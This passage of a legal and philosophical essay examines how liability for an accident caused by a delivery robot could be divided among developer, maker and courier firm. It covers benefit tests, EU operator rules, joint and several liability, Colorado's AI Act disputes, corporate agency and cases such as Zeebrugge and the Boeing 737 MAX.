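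These shares change if we count other benefits. Suppose customers saved $1,000,000 between them because robots were cheaper than vans. Including their savings doubles the total benefit, so each company's share halves and the customers owe $500,000, perhaps through a charge on deliveries. Or suppose we measure benefit by the rise in each company's stock-market value. The developer's value has risen by $8,000,000 because investors expect its software to run many more robots, while the maker's has risen by $2,000,000 and the courier firm's shares have become worthless. The developer would then owe $800,000.

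We could also count as benefit only the money each company saved by failing to take precautions. The developer saved $90,000, the maker $40,000 and the courier firm $10,000.

| Benefit counted | Developer | Maker | Courier firm | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | $100,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 | $0 |
| Profit and customers' savings | $50,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Rise in stock-market value | $800,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $0 |
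| Money saved on precautions | $643,000 | $286,000 | $71,000 | $0 |

Even the profit figures depend partly on how well each company negotiated. If the developer had persuaded the courier firm to pay $200,000 more for the software, the developer's share of the damages would have risen from 10% to 30%, although the robot and the total profit would have been the same.

### The EU's definition of an operator

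*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies for the European Commission, recommends strict liability for operators of technologies that can typically cause significant harm in public spaces, such as delivery robots. It defines the operator as whoever both controls the risk of running the technology and benefits from running it.

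A system can have two operators. The *frontend operator* decides when and where to use it, as the courier firm does with its robots. The *backend operator* continuously defines the system's features and supports it, and benefits from the fees or data it collects. The robot's developer would be a backend operator if it kept updating the software. A maker that only sold the robot would be neither kind of operator, but it could still be liable for a defective product.

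The experts would place strict liability on whichever operator had more control. They rejected benefit as the test because it is "often very difficult to quantify". Benefit still helps to determine who counts as an operator, but this requirement probably excludes few companies, because almost any business that runs or supports a robot expects to gain from it.

In 2020 the European Parliament proposed a regulation based on similar ideas. Its definition of a frontend operator included benefit, but its definition of a backend operator mentioned only control. If several operators were liable, they would divide the cost according to how much control each had.

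In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the Parliament, Bertolini (2025) keeps the combined test. He recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems, imposed on a single operator who controls the system and benefits economically from its use. But he finds the 2020 definition of an operator ambiguous, since with a self-driving car it could cover the manufacturer, the mechanic, the network provider and the company running a connected road. He suggests that the law could refer to the AI Act's providers and deployers instead, which would remove benefit from the definition.

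No EU legislation has adopted the benefit test. The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive dealt with fault and proof of causation, and the Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*). That left the AI Act and a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 (Bird & Bird, *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*). Members of the Parliament have since called for the withdrawn directive to be revived, and the Commission has defended its decision (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Reviving the directive would not introduce the benefit test, since it never included one.

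### Profitable companies and careless ones

The most obvious objection is that profit has little to do with wrongdoing. If the courier firm doubled its profits by finding cheaper electricity, its share of the damages would rise, although its robots would be no more dangerous. Keating can reply that strict liability was never meant to depend on fault. This is a good answer to a company that wants to leave the loss with the pedestrian, but it does little to justify making a careful company pay more than a reckless one because the careful company is better run.

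Dividing by profit can also weaken the incentive to prevent accidents. As we have seen, the maker has a reason to fit better brakes only if it bears more than 20% of the loss. Its actual profit gives it a 30% share, which is enough. If it had earned only $50,000, its share would have been about 7%, and keeping the weak brakes would have saved it money.

Many developers of new technology make no profit. Uber's self-driving division was losing money when its test car killed Elaine Herzberg. Under a strict profit test, the division would have owed nothing, while the safety driver could have owed something because she earned wages. Counting revenue instead would cover companies that sell at a loss, but not a developer that gives away an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. Thousands of businesses might build a flawed model of this kind into their products without paying the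 developer.

The Product Liability Directive has a similar exemption for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into its product is still liable for defects in the software. The exemption seems fair to a volunteer who publishes code as a hobby. It would be less fair to extend it to a large company that gives away a model to attract customers for its other services. The company expects to benefit, but perhaps years later, and nobody can say how much of its eventual profit will come from the free model.

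The public benefits too. If robots replace vans, people who never order anything may get quieter streets, but no court could charge each of them for that benefit. Even the pedestrian may have benefited. If she had saved $20 on deliveries, a rule that charged customers half their savings would make her pay $10 toward her own compensation.

A narrower rule that counted only gains from wrongdoing would not raise enough money. The companies saved $140,000 by skipping precautions, so handing over all of it would leave the pedestrian $860,000 short. In *Benefiting from the Wrongdoing of Others*, Goodin and Barry (2014) consider using public money to make up such shortfalls. The rule also requires deciding which gains come from a wrong, which *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* acknowledges is difficult for any theory of this kind.

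### Funding compensation without assigning blame

Defenders of the benefit view can accept much of this and reply that benefit is a basis for funding compensation, not for assigning blame. They are right about blame. If we think worse of the courier firm because it overloaded the robot out of greed, we are judging its motive. A firm that did the same out of greed but lost money would deserve just as much blame.

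Some judges have valued strict liability because it separates payment from blame. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a Washington State medical case, one judge preferred it to negligence because a finding of negligence puts "a stigma of moral blame" on doctors. Keating (2025), in *Reasonableness and Risk*, regards strict liability as liability for a conditional wrong rather than merely a price for causing harm. On his view, a company that injures somebody through a reasonable risk wrongs her if it fails to compensate her. We could then blame a profitable company for refusing to pay, even if it did not deserve blame for the accident.

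The arguments only partly support the claim about funding. They give a good reason to charge the robot business and its customers instead of the pedestrian, but no reliable way to divide one accident's bill among three companies. The EU experts' decision to rely on control when there are two operators is consistent with this.

Benefit is more useful for raising money in advance, because a fund can charge for something easy to count, such as deliveries, without working out anybody's profit. The expert group suggested compensation funds for victims who have a valid claim that nobody can pay. The insolvent courier firm's $600,000 share under the profit rule would be such a claim. If one claim of that size went unpaid for every six million robot deliveries, a charge of ten cents per delivery would cover it.

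*Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* explains that the beneficiary-pays principle directs the gains from a wrong to the victims of that wrong, not to a general pool. A delivery fund would not quite fit this principle, because it would pool the money and charge the customers of careful couriers for injuries caused by careless ones. That charge is easier to defend as insurance than as making people give up gains they should not have had.

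## Making each contributor liable for the whole

Few accident victims can turn to a compensation fund when one of the companies that injured them has no money, so most depend on ordinary liability rules. Under *several liability*, also called proportionate liability, each defendant owes the victim only its own share, so she loses whatever an insolvent defendant should have paid. Under *joint and several liability*, she can recover the whole loss from any one liable defendant, and the defendants have to settle their shares among themselves.

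### How the rule works

Joint and several liability applies when two or more wrongdoers are liable for the same indivisible harm. In *Burlington Northern*, the judge used rough arithmetic to divide the contamination, and the railways owed 9% of the cost. If the judge had found no way to divide it, they could have owed far more.

The pedestrian's injuries are indivisible, and all three robot companies are at fault. If she sues only the maker, it has to pay her the full $1,000,000, and her part in the dispute is then over. The maker can bring *contribution claims* (claims by a defendant who has paid more than its share) against the other two. Based on the court's findings of fault, the developer's share is $200,000 and the courier firm's is $500,000. If all three companies could pay, each would end up paying its own share, as it would under several liability.

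But the courier firm is insolvent. Under several liability, the pedestrian would collect $200,000 from the developer and $300,000 from the maker, and lose the other $500,000. Under joint and several liability, she collects the full $1 million, and the two solvent companies cover the courier firm's half. Their shares of the fault are 20% and 30%, so they split it 2 to 3. The developer pays another $200,000, for a total of $400,000, and the maker pays another $300,000, for a total of $600,000.

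The result is the same if she sues the developer first, because the developer can then recover $600,000 from the maker. Still, neither company wants to be sued first, because that company must pay the full $1,000,000 at once and then try to recover the other's share. By then, the other company may have run out of money.

These figures assume that solvent defendants split an insolvent defendant's share, as contribution rules often require. In the channelling example, the maker lost $800,000 because it could recover only the developer's own 20%.

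The two rules therefore differ mainly when a defendant has no money or has disappeared. In *Drifting Towards Proportionate Liability* (2015), the legal scholars Kit Barker and Jenny Steele reduce the debate to whether the victim, the remaining wrongdoers, or both should bear the loss in that situation.

### Why the wrongdoers should bear the missing share

The American legal scholar Richard Wright has defended joint and several liability since the 1980s. In his view, a wrongdoer who helped cause an indivisible injury is responsible for all of it, and its percentage share measures only how its responsibility compares with that of others. Suppose nobody had been at fault for the failed brakes or the overweight cargo. The developer would then have been the only wrongdoer, and would normally have owed the pedestrian $1,000,000 for the same software. It is hard to see why the carelessness of two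 other companies should reduce that debt by $800,000.

Kaiserman would reject this argument, because he thinks the developer should owe only part of the loss even if the other causes were natural. But courts generally make a lone wrongdoer pay in full for an indivisible injury, so they need a reason to charge a wrongdoer less when other people were careless too.

Supporters of several liability often argue from *comparative negligence*, the rule that reduces a victim's damages according to her own share of the fault. If courts can divide responsibility between a victim and a defendant, it seems only consistent to divide it between defendants too. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* describes comparative negligence and joint liability as "difficult to square" with each other.

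Barker and Steele reply that the two rules divide different things, which they compare to two cakes. The first is the victim's loss, and she bears part of it if she was partly at fault. The second is liability for the rest, which falls only on the people who wronged her. She has no share of that liability unless she also breached a duty to them.

Suppose the pedestrian was 10% at fault because she was looking at her phone, and the three companies share the other 90% in the same proportions as before. Under comparative negligence with joint liability, she bears $100,000 of the loss and recovers $900,000. Under several liability, the developer owes $180,000 and the maker $270,000, but the courier firm is insolvent and cannot pay its $450,000 share. She therefore recovers only $450,000 and bears the other $550,000.

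History also counts against the argument from consistency. Britain introduced comparative negligence in 1945 to help careless victims, who until then had usually recovered nothing, and has kept joint liability alongside it ever since. Barker and Steele regard the percentages as a rough compromise, since courts weigh fault and causal contribution together without a common scale. A rough figure is much better than no compensation for a careless victim, but it is a weaker basis for limiting an innocent victim's claim against a solvent wrongdoer to, say, 20% of her loss.

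I think they are right that comparative negligence does not commit anyone to several liability.

 They have a harder time with defendants who were barely at fault.

### When one per cent pays for everything

In *Walt Disney World Co. v. Wood* (1987), a man drove into the back of his fiancée's car on a Disney ride and injured her. A jury found him 85% at fault, her 14% and Disney 1%. The Florida Supreme Court upheld a judgment that made Disney pay 86% of her damages, covering the man's share as well as its own. Florida's legislature later abolished this rule for most negligence claims, so when a Florida jury in 2025 found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash, the company owed only its own share of the compensatory damages.

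Disney's complaint has a fairly good answer when the victim is innocent. Somebody has to bear the missing share, and a defendant with 1% of the fault has a weaker claim to escape it than a victim with none. That answer doesn't work in the Disney case, because the victim was fourteen times as much at fault as Disney.

Joint liability can also lead victims to look for a wealthy company with a slight connection to the accident. According to *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety*, an article on construction, the rule may make minor contributors too cautious. For instance, a company that sells maps to hundreds of robot fleets might refuse to supply small couriers because it could end up paying for their mistakes.

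Barker and Steele find little evidence for claims by businesses and their insurers that joint liability raises premiums and leads firms to withdraw useful services. Every Australian jurisdiction introduced several liability for property damage and economic loss between 2002 and 2005, after a large insurer collapsed. Yet a study of personal injury cases found that litigation rates had been stable or falling before the insurance crisis. Premiums fell after the reforms, but governments had changed many other rules at the same time and market conditions had improved.

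Australia kept joint liability for personal injury, so the pedestrian would still recover in full there. Many American states have done nearly the reverse, restricting joint liability for pain and suffering while keeping it for financial losses. Barker and Steele find this baffling, because they think protecting people's bodies matters more than protecting their money.

### Thresholds and reallocation

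By one count, only eight US states still had pure joint and several liability, and another eight had pure several liability. Most others used a compromise between the two.

A common rule is a fault threshold, which makes a defendant liable for the whole loss only if its share of the fault is large enough. Texas set its threshold at 10% in 1988 and raised it to 50% in 1995, according to *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2009). Other states apply joint liability only to economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings. The table shows how these rules would apply to the robot case, where the pedestrian is not at fault. For the last row, suppose that $600,000 of her loss is economic.

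| Rule | Pedestrian receives | Developer pays | Maker pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $500,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Joint liability from 50% of the fault | $500,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Joint liability from 25% of the fault | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Joint liability for economic loss only | $800,000 | $320,000 | $480,000 |

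The 50% threshold doesn't help the pedestrian, because the only company that reaches it is the insolvent one. The 25% threshold gives her full compensation but makes the maker pay the courier firm's entire share. It also makes the amount the maker owes depend heavily on a rough estimate. If the court had assigned 20% to the developer, 25% to the maker and 55% to the courier firm, the maker would owe $800,000. Moving one percentage point from the maker to the courier firm would reduce that to $240,000.

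Reallocation avoids these jumps. The court divides an unpaid share among everyone else at fault, including the victim, in proportion to their fault. An innocent victim bears none of it, so in the robot case the results are the same as under joint liability. If the pedestrian was 10% at fault, the courier firm's unpaid share is $450,000. She bears about $82,000 of that, plus her own $100,000 share, and recovers about $818,000, compared with $900,000 under joint liability and $450,000 under several liability.

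According to Barker and Steele, Wright accepts reallocation as fair. It would also have helped Disney, because the injured woman would have borne most of her fiancé's share if he could not pay. The law reformer Andrew Burrows rejects it as too complicated and potentially bad for victims, but the arithmetic is not difficult once a court has set the percentages. It seems the easiest compromise to defend, because it protects an innocent victim completely and makes a careless one share the risk.

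In 2014, New Zealand's Law Commission recommended keeping joint liability but letting courts relieve a defendant with only minor responsibility if paying the full damages would be unduly harsh. The victim would still have to receive an effective remedy and at least half of her loss. This would directly address cases like Disney's, but defendants and insurers would find it harder to predict what they might owe.

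### The EU's rules for defective products

The European Union imposes joint liability for defective products, and its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly defines software as a product. The 1985 directive, which also provides for joint liability, still governs products that reached the market before 9 December 2026.

The manufacturer of the finished product is liable for its defects, including those caused by a component. The manufacturer of a defective component, such as software, is also liable if the component made the product defective and the finished product's manufacturer consented to or controlled its inclusion. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it is liable as a manufacturer.

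Victims may find it hard to sue a manufacturer outside the EU, so the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are also liable. If there is neither, liability extends to the company that stores and ships the product. Distributors and some online marketplaces can also become liable if they fail to name a responsible company within a month of the victim's request.

If the robot were a new product in the EU, the pedestrian could claim the full amount from the maker, for the robot as a whole, or from the developer, for the software. The courier firm only used the robot, so she would need a different basis for suing it, such as negligence. But she might not need to sue it, because a manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes her by showing that somebody else's conduct, such as the overloading, contributed to the harm. Her own fault could still reduce her compensation.

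A company that pays can seek *recourse*, the EU's term for contribution, from the others under national law. The directive's one exception is that a manufacturer can give up this right in its contract with a small company that supplies software for its product, and the agreement is binding. A small company has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, counting its partner and linked companies.

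The robot's developer has 200 engineers, so it would not qualify. If it had been small enough and the maker had signed such a waiver, the maker could have paid the pedestrian $1,000,000 and been unable to recover any of it from the developer. The pedestrian could still have sued the developer, because the waiver doesn't affect victims' claims. Waivers make it easier for small firms to sell software to large manufacturers, which can test it and insure against its faults. But a small firm whose customer has signed a waiver also has less to lose from careless work.

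### Colorado's dispute over developers and deployers

American legislators have come close to adopting joint liability specifically for AI. In 2024, Colorado passed an AI Act to protect people from discrimination by systems that help decide, for example, who gets a job or a loan. In August 2025, before the act took effect, the governor called a special session, and legislators tried to rewrite it.

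The main proposal was Colorado's *Senate Bill 25B-004*, sponsored in the Senate by the majority leader, Robert Rodriguez. The committee's version would have made a system's developer and deployer jointly and severally liable for any violation of law that the deployer's use of the system "facilitated". This would have overridden a Colorado statute that generally limits each defendant's liability in an injury case to its own percentage of fault.

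The bill went further than ordinary joint liability, which applies only to parties who are each already liable for the harm. A developer could have owed the whole loss because a customer had broken the law, even if nobody proved that the developer had broken it too. To avoid liability, the developer would have had to show that the customer had misused the system and that the developer had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse. It would also have had to show that it had specifically prohibited the misuse, or that it neither intended nor could have foreseen it.

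*Colorado's AI Act*, by Simon, describes how the deal collapsed. More than 100 companies and organisations had hired about 150 lobbyists to influence the bill. On Sunday 24 August, leading Democrats told colleagues that they had the framework of an agreement. During the Senate debate, Rodriguez removed the protections for developers, and the technology industry considered the resulting liability unacceptable. He then offered to withdraw the liability provision, but by Monday it was too late to save the agreement. He replaced the entire bill with one that only delayed the AI Act from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The governor signed it on 28 August, according to Akin Gump's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025).

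The industry's objection had some merit once those protections were gone, because a developer could have had to pay for harm from a use it had forbidden, warned against and tried to block. The usual argument for joint liability applied better to the bill with the protections in place, since it would then mostly have affected developers who could have done something about the problem.

In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a narrower law that rejects this approach. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* explains that in discrimination cases, courts will divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The law adds no joint and several liability beyond what already exists, and a developer is not liable if the deployer used the system for an unintended purpose. If an employer using a discriminatory hiring system goes bankrupt, a rejected applicant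 may therefore be unable to recover the employer's share from the developer.

The new law does stop companies from using contracts to escape their own share of the liability. It voids clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts involving these systems (Holland & Knight, 2026), so a large developer cannot contractually require a small employer to pay for discrimination that was the developer's fault.

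The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). In October, Mills reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) that enforcement was suspended because of the suit, which xAI had filed against the earlier Act. The state was still preparing detailed rules.

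### Accidental deaths after states changed the rule

Joint liability clearly helps victims after an accident, but it might also affect how many accidents happen. The choice of rule matters in many lawsuits. In the 75 largest US counties in 1992, about two-thirds of product liability suits named more than one defendant.

Carvell and colleagues studied what happened when American states restricted joint liability, usually by introducing a fault threshold. Using death certificates from 1981 to 2004, they compared changes in death rates between states that had restricted the rule and states that had not. They controlled for factors including income, unemployment, alcohol consumption and the age of the population, and allowed each state's death rate to follow its own long-term trend. They excluded car accidents, which many other laws affect, and drug overdoses, which rarely lead to lawsuits. More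 than half of the remaining deaths were from falls, drownings, suffocation and fires.

Accidental deaths of this kind fell by 2.8% after a state restricted joint liability, or by about 3.4% when the researchers accounted for other changes to injury law. If every state had done the same, roughly 1,400 to 1,700 fewer people would have died each year. The effect appeared among children aged five or under and people aged 65 or over, with almost none among working-age adults.

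Several checks support the result. Death rates did not change significantly in the two years before a reform, and the estimated effect grew to 4.6% for reforms more than five years old. Deaths outside hospitals also fell, so better medical treatment probably does not explain the decline.

Carvell and colleagues suggest that reducing some companies' liability saved lives by making *judgment-proof* parties, who cannot pay a court award, more careful. Under joint liability, the robot's developer and maker gain nothing by proving that the courier firm was more at fault, because they have to cover its share anyway. Under several liability, each percentage point of fault they shift to the courier firm saves them $10,000 between them, so they have a reason to bring it into the case, where its managers may have to produce records and give evidence. That prospect might make even a firm with no money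 more careful. The change would also affect parties who could pay but whom victims seldom sued.

This explanation is plausible, but it is less well supported than the fall in deaths itself, because the study did not observe anyone's precautions. The owners of an empty company would also probably not worry much about going to court.

In the researchers' economic model, restricting joint liability does not always improve safety. Ideally, each party would pay for the extra harm that its carelessness caused, given what the others did. These amounts need not add up to the loss. If a contractor and a subcontractor could each have prevented a $1,000,000 accident alone, each one's carelessness made a $1,000,000 difference, so each should pay the full amount. Any rule that makes them split the loss gives at least one of them too little reason to be careful. If an accident can be prevented only when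 both are careful, splitting the loss can make them too careful. The robot accident combines the two situations.

Rubin and Shepherd (2007) had reached a different result in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*. They estimated that restrictions on injury lawsuits between 1981 and 2000 were associated with about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths overall. Restricting joint liability did not contribute to this figure and, in their main analysis, was associated with about 2% more deaths, although that estimate was not statistically significant.

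The disagreement depends partly on how the researchers handled the data. Rubin and Shepherd included drug overdoses, which were rising for reasons largely unrelated to liability, and their main analysis did not give each state its own trend. When they added those trends, their estimate for joint liability changed to about 1.4% fewer deaths, again not significant. When they instead included car accidents, restricting joint liability was associated with 2.7% more deaths, a significant result. Carvell and colleagues found no effect on car deaths. Carvell and colleagues' choices seem better suited to isolating the effect of joint liability, but a result that changes direction depending on which deaths are counted and how trends are handled is not very secure.

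Four years before the study by Carvell and colleagues, the consumer group Public Citizen attacked similar research, an earlier draft by Rubin and Shepherd that had estimated 14,222 fewer deaths, in *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths* (2005). Public Citizen objected that many accidental deaths have nothing to do with lawsuits, that the draft left out car accidents and safety regulation, and that it relied on changes in the first year after a reform, too soon for the courts to have much effect. It also noted that poisonings had risen from 9% to 28% of the deaths and that in 1999 officials had changed how they classified deaths.

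Some of these criticisms apply less to the later study. Carvell and colleagues removed overdoses and found larger effects from older reforms, as one would expect if people needed time to adjust. They also compared states within the same year, which should remove much of the effect of a national change in classification. But they left out car accidents too, and did not measure safety regulation directly. In many of the falls and drownings in their data, the family probably had nobody to sue.

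Some evidence from medicine suggests that joint liability may make people less careful. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a review of research, describes a study of US hospital records from 1994 to 2007 in which restricting joint liability reduced preventable complications. Hospitals usually have more money than individual doctors, so joint liability may have given doctors less reason to be careful.

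### What this means for AI companies

None of these studies examined AI companies, and the accidental-death data end in 2004. Companies that train models are quite different from landlords who fix a staircase because a tenant might sue. The studies make it hard to claim that joint liability always improves safety, but they do not show that abolishing it would make autonomous systems safer.

Carvell and colleagues give a reason to expect the opposite in some industries. Joint liability puts the most pressure on whoever has the most money, usually a large organisation. If large organisations are also good at preventing harm, restricting the rule should lead to more accidents. This reasoning may well apply to a wealthy developer that can correct a model's mistake for every customer at once.

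*The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* explains that economists generally favour joint liability when one party is well placed to supervise the rest, as a main contractor supervises subcontractors. They tend to prefer several liability when the parties act independently. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can monitor its customers to some extent and cut off those who misuse the model. The developer of an open-weight model has much less control after release, so the threat of liability for others' misuse is less likely to improve anything except its decision whether to release the model.

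The robot's maker could supervise the courier firm. Suppose that checking the loads would cost the maker $20,000, on top of the $50,000 for better brakes and proper loading, and that the courier firm will not contribute because it expects to be insolvent. The maker would then have to spend $70,000 to prevent the accident. Without these precautions, a one in five chance of an accident gives the maker an expected bill of $60,000 under several liability and $120,000 under joint liability, so the precautions are worth paying for only under joint liability.

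Several liability would also reward companies for working with partners who have few assets. A developer could hand its riskiest testing to a small contractor of this kind, and any fault a court assigned to the contractor would reduce what the developer owed. Joint liability removes that advantage if the developer was careless too. If only the contractor was careless, the developer would still owe nothing, unless the law made it liable for the contractor's mistakes as employers are for their employees' mistakes.

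## Holding organisations liable as single bodies

When an employer pays for an employee's mistake, the claim depends on that employee having done something wrong. But an accident can happen even when each member of staff does a reasonable job. For example, a company may run a schedule that leaves nobody time for a safety check, or keep test results where the people making decisions never see them. Some philosophers conclude that the organisation itself is the wrongdoer in these cases. They argue that it should answer as one agent because its procedures failed, and that a victim should not have to trace the failure to any particular member.

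The courier firm in the robot case may be an example. The loader had no time to weigh the cargo. His manager may have been working to a schedule based on sales forecasts, and the forecasts may have been sensible when they were made. An investigator could trace the overloading of the robot back to the hiring budget without finding anyone who deserves much blame.

### How a company can have a view of its own

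The philosopher Peter French pointed out that some descriptions can be true only of groups. His examples, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), include "disbanded" and "passed an amendment". This alone is weak evidence that groups are moral agents, since a crowd can disband without being one. French's stronger argument, from 1979, is that a company has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who decides what and rules for when a decision counts as the company's. Suppose three directors approve a new robot, one for a bonus, one to please the chairman and one because she wants to go home. If they followed the rules and the robot fits the company's policy of expanding into deliveries, the company approved it in order to expand, although none of them voted for that reason.

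Christian List and Philip Pettit go further in *Group Agency* (2011), arguing that a group's conclusions can differ from those of its members. Suppose a company's policy is to release a robot if, and only if, its sensors and brakes are both safe. A committee of three votes as follows:

| | Are the sensors safe? | Are the brakes safe? | Should the company release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | No | No |
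| Tester | No | Yes | No |
| Manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company follows the majority on every question, it contradicts its own policy by judging both parts safe and still refusing to release the robot. It can avoid this by voting only on whether each part is safe and letting those results decide the release. But then it releases a robot that two of the three members think is unsafe.

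List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is general. No voting rule can guarantee consistent answers to connected questions like these if it accepts every consistent set of views from each member, counts the members equally, and settles each question in the same way, using only the votes on that question. To stay consistent without obeying one member, a group will sometimes have to adopt an answer that most of its members reject.

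Pettit thinks an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand and assess the options, and can act on its assessment. A well-organised company can meet all three conditions. He also worries that if only individuals could be responsible, people would have an incentive to escape responsibility by organising themselves so that no individual was ever at fault.

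Some members of the committee are still to blame, though. The engineer and the tester both thought the robot was unsafe, and either could have objected before the release. The example shows that we cannot always work out a company's judgment by asking its members for theirs.

Critics doubt that this is enough for blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jan Narveson holds that only individuals can literally bear full responsibility, and Matthew Baddorf argues that groups cannot be responsible because they are not conscious. These are serious objections to resenting a company as we would resent a person, but they matter much less for liability. Holding a company liable can work even if the company is not conscious, as long as it can pay damages and the people running it will change its procedures to avoid paying more.

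### The *Herald of Free Enterprise*

Pettit's best-known real case is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British car ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, killing 193 people. It had sailed with its bow doors open, and the sea flooded the car deck.

The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer had to make sure somebody closed them, but he also had to be on the bridge before departure, and he left when he thought he saw the assistant bosun coming. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge. Under his standing orders, he was to assume the ship was ready unless somebody reported a problem.

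Mr Justice Sheen, who led the official inquiry, criticised these men but also found faults much higher in the company, which he described as "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. The company's ships had gone to sea with their doors open at least five times before, and managers who knew about some of these incidents had not warned other captains. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, and managers had treated the request as a joke.

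An inquest jury returned verdicts of unlawful killing, and prosecutors charged the company and seven individuals with manslaughter. In 1990 the judge ruled that a company could commit manslaughter, but only if somebody senior enough to embody the company was personally guilty. Prosecutors could not combine the lesser faults of several people. They also had to prove that the risk of sailing with open doors would have been obvious to the defendants. Information about the earlier incidents had spread so poorly that prosecutors could not show the senior defendants knew of them. The judge told the jury to acquit the company and five of the individuals, and prosecutors dropped the case against the other two.

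Failing to pass on information was one of the company's worst faults, yet it protected the managers and, through them, the company. Parliament eventually changed the rule with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. Under the Act, an organisation is guilty if the way it managed or organised its activities caused a death and fell far below what could reasonably be expected of it. Senior managers must have played a substantial part in the failure, but none of them has to be guilty of a crime.

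Kaiserman doubts there are any cases in which a group is responsible for a harm and no member ever was. A drunk driver may have no control at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. A doctor who skips compulsory training on a drug is responsible if the drug later harms her patient, even if she did not know of the danger when she gave it. Similarly, members of a badly run company may be responsible because they failed to fix its procedures when they could have. If the courts cannot hold them liable, Kaiserman regards that as a problem for the law, not for moral judgment.

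This reply works well for the ferry, where particular managers refused the warning lights and kept quiet about earlier incidents. It works less well if nobody really chose the procedure. A company's fault-reporting system may have grown up over twenty years, through a merger and several software changes, and none of the people who altered it may have had reason to expect an accident. Such cases are probably rare, but the argument for treating a company as one body does not depend on their being common, because a victim can often prove that a company's procedures were bad without being able to prove who made them so.

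### Employers and common enterprises

Courts made companies pay as single bodies long before philosophers argued about group agents. Vicarious liability is the main example. English courts hold an employer liable for someone else's wrong if the wrongdoer was an employee or in a similar position, and the wrong was closely connected with the work that person was authorised to do.

The rule may not cover the robot's loader. If a careful person with so little time would have loaded the robot in the same way, he was not negligent, so he committed no wrong for which the firm could be vicariously liable. The firm is still liable, because it was itself negligent in giving him too little time. That claim concerns the firm's own procedures and is much closer to French's view.

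Suppose instead that the loader had plenty of time and ignored the scales. The firm would be vicariously liable, but he would remain personally liable too. Because the firm is insolvent, the pedestrian could in principle claim the full $1,000,000 from him.

An employee may still have to pay even if the firm can. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver injured his father, who worked for the same company. The employer's insurer paid the father, and the House of Lords let it recover the money from the son. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or deliberate misconduct. Without such protection, a company can pass the cost of its liability on to the employees least able to afford it.

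Vicarious liability also does not usually extend beyond the firm. The developer does not employ the courier firm, and a robot cannot be anyone's employee because it has no legal personality.

In *Machines Without Principals* (2014), the American law professor David Vladeck proposed treating the companies that design, program and build a driverless car as a *common enterprise*. They would be strictly liable together, and nobody would have to establish which of them failed. He was mainly concerned with accidents that nobody can explain. He took the idea from consumer protection law, where US courts sometimes hold several companies liable for one another's actions because they share owners, offices, staff or money.

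The robot's developer and maker would probably count as a common enterprise because they built the robot together, while the courier firm only used it. The pedestrian could then collect $1,000,000 from either the developer or the maker without proving that the software or the brakes were at fault. The two companies could divide the bill as they would under joint and several liability, with the developer paying $400,000 and the maker $600,000.

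The results differ when one of the companies has done nothing wrong. If the maker had fitted perfect brakes, it would owe nothing under ordinary joint liability in negligence, but as a member of the enterprise it could still have to pay the pedestrian's full damages. Vladeck's rule would also fill the liability gap in the Law Commission's household robot example, where every company had taken proper care. Holding careful companies liable seems reasonable when they choose their partners and can agree in advance who will bear such losses.

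Treating companies as a single body is harder to justify when they have never dealt with each other. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) raises the case of a business that builds an agent on an open model, hosts it in the cloud and harms another company. The model's developer may never have heard of the business. If the developer and the business counted as a common enterprise, almost anyone who published useful software could belong to thousands of enterprises at once.

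### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the most thoroughly litigated example of corporate responsibility for an automated system. A flight control program called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's approval when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. All 346 people on board the two aircraft died.

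According to a Seattle Times article on AviationPros, a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, which then kept activating and pushed so hard that a pilot could not counter it by pulling on the control column alone. Another company supplied the software, but to Boeing's specification. A congressional committee concluded in 2020 that the causes included engineers' faulty assumptions, managers' lack of openness and weak oversight by the regulator.

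At least one person at Boeing may have been responsible. The committee found that an employee had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. That employee had noticed the danger, and other people decided what to do about it.

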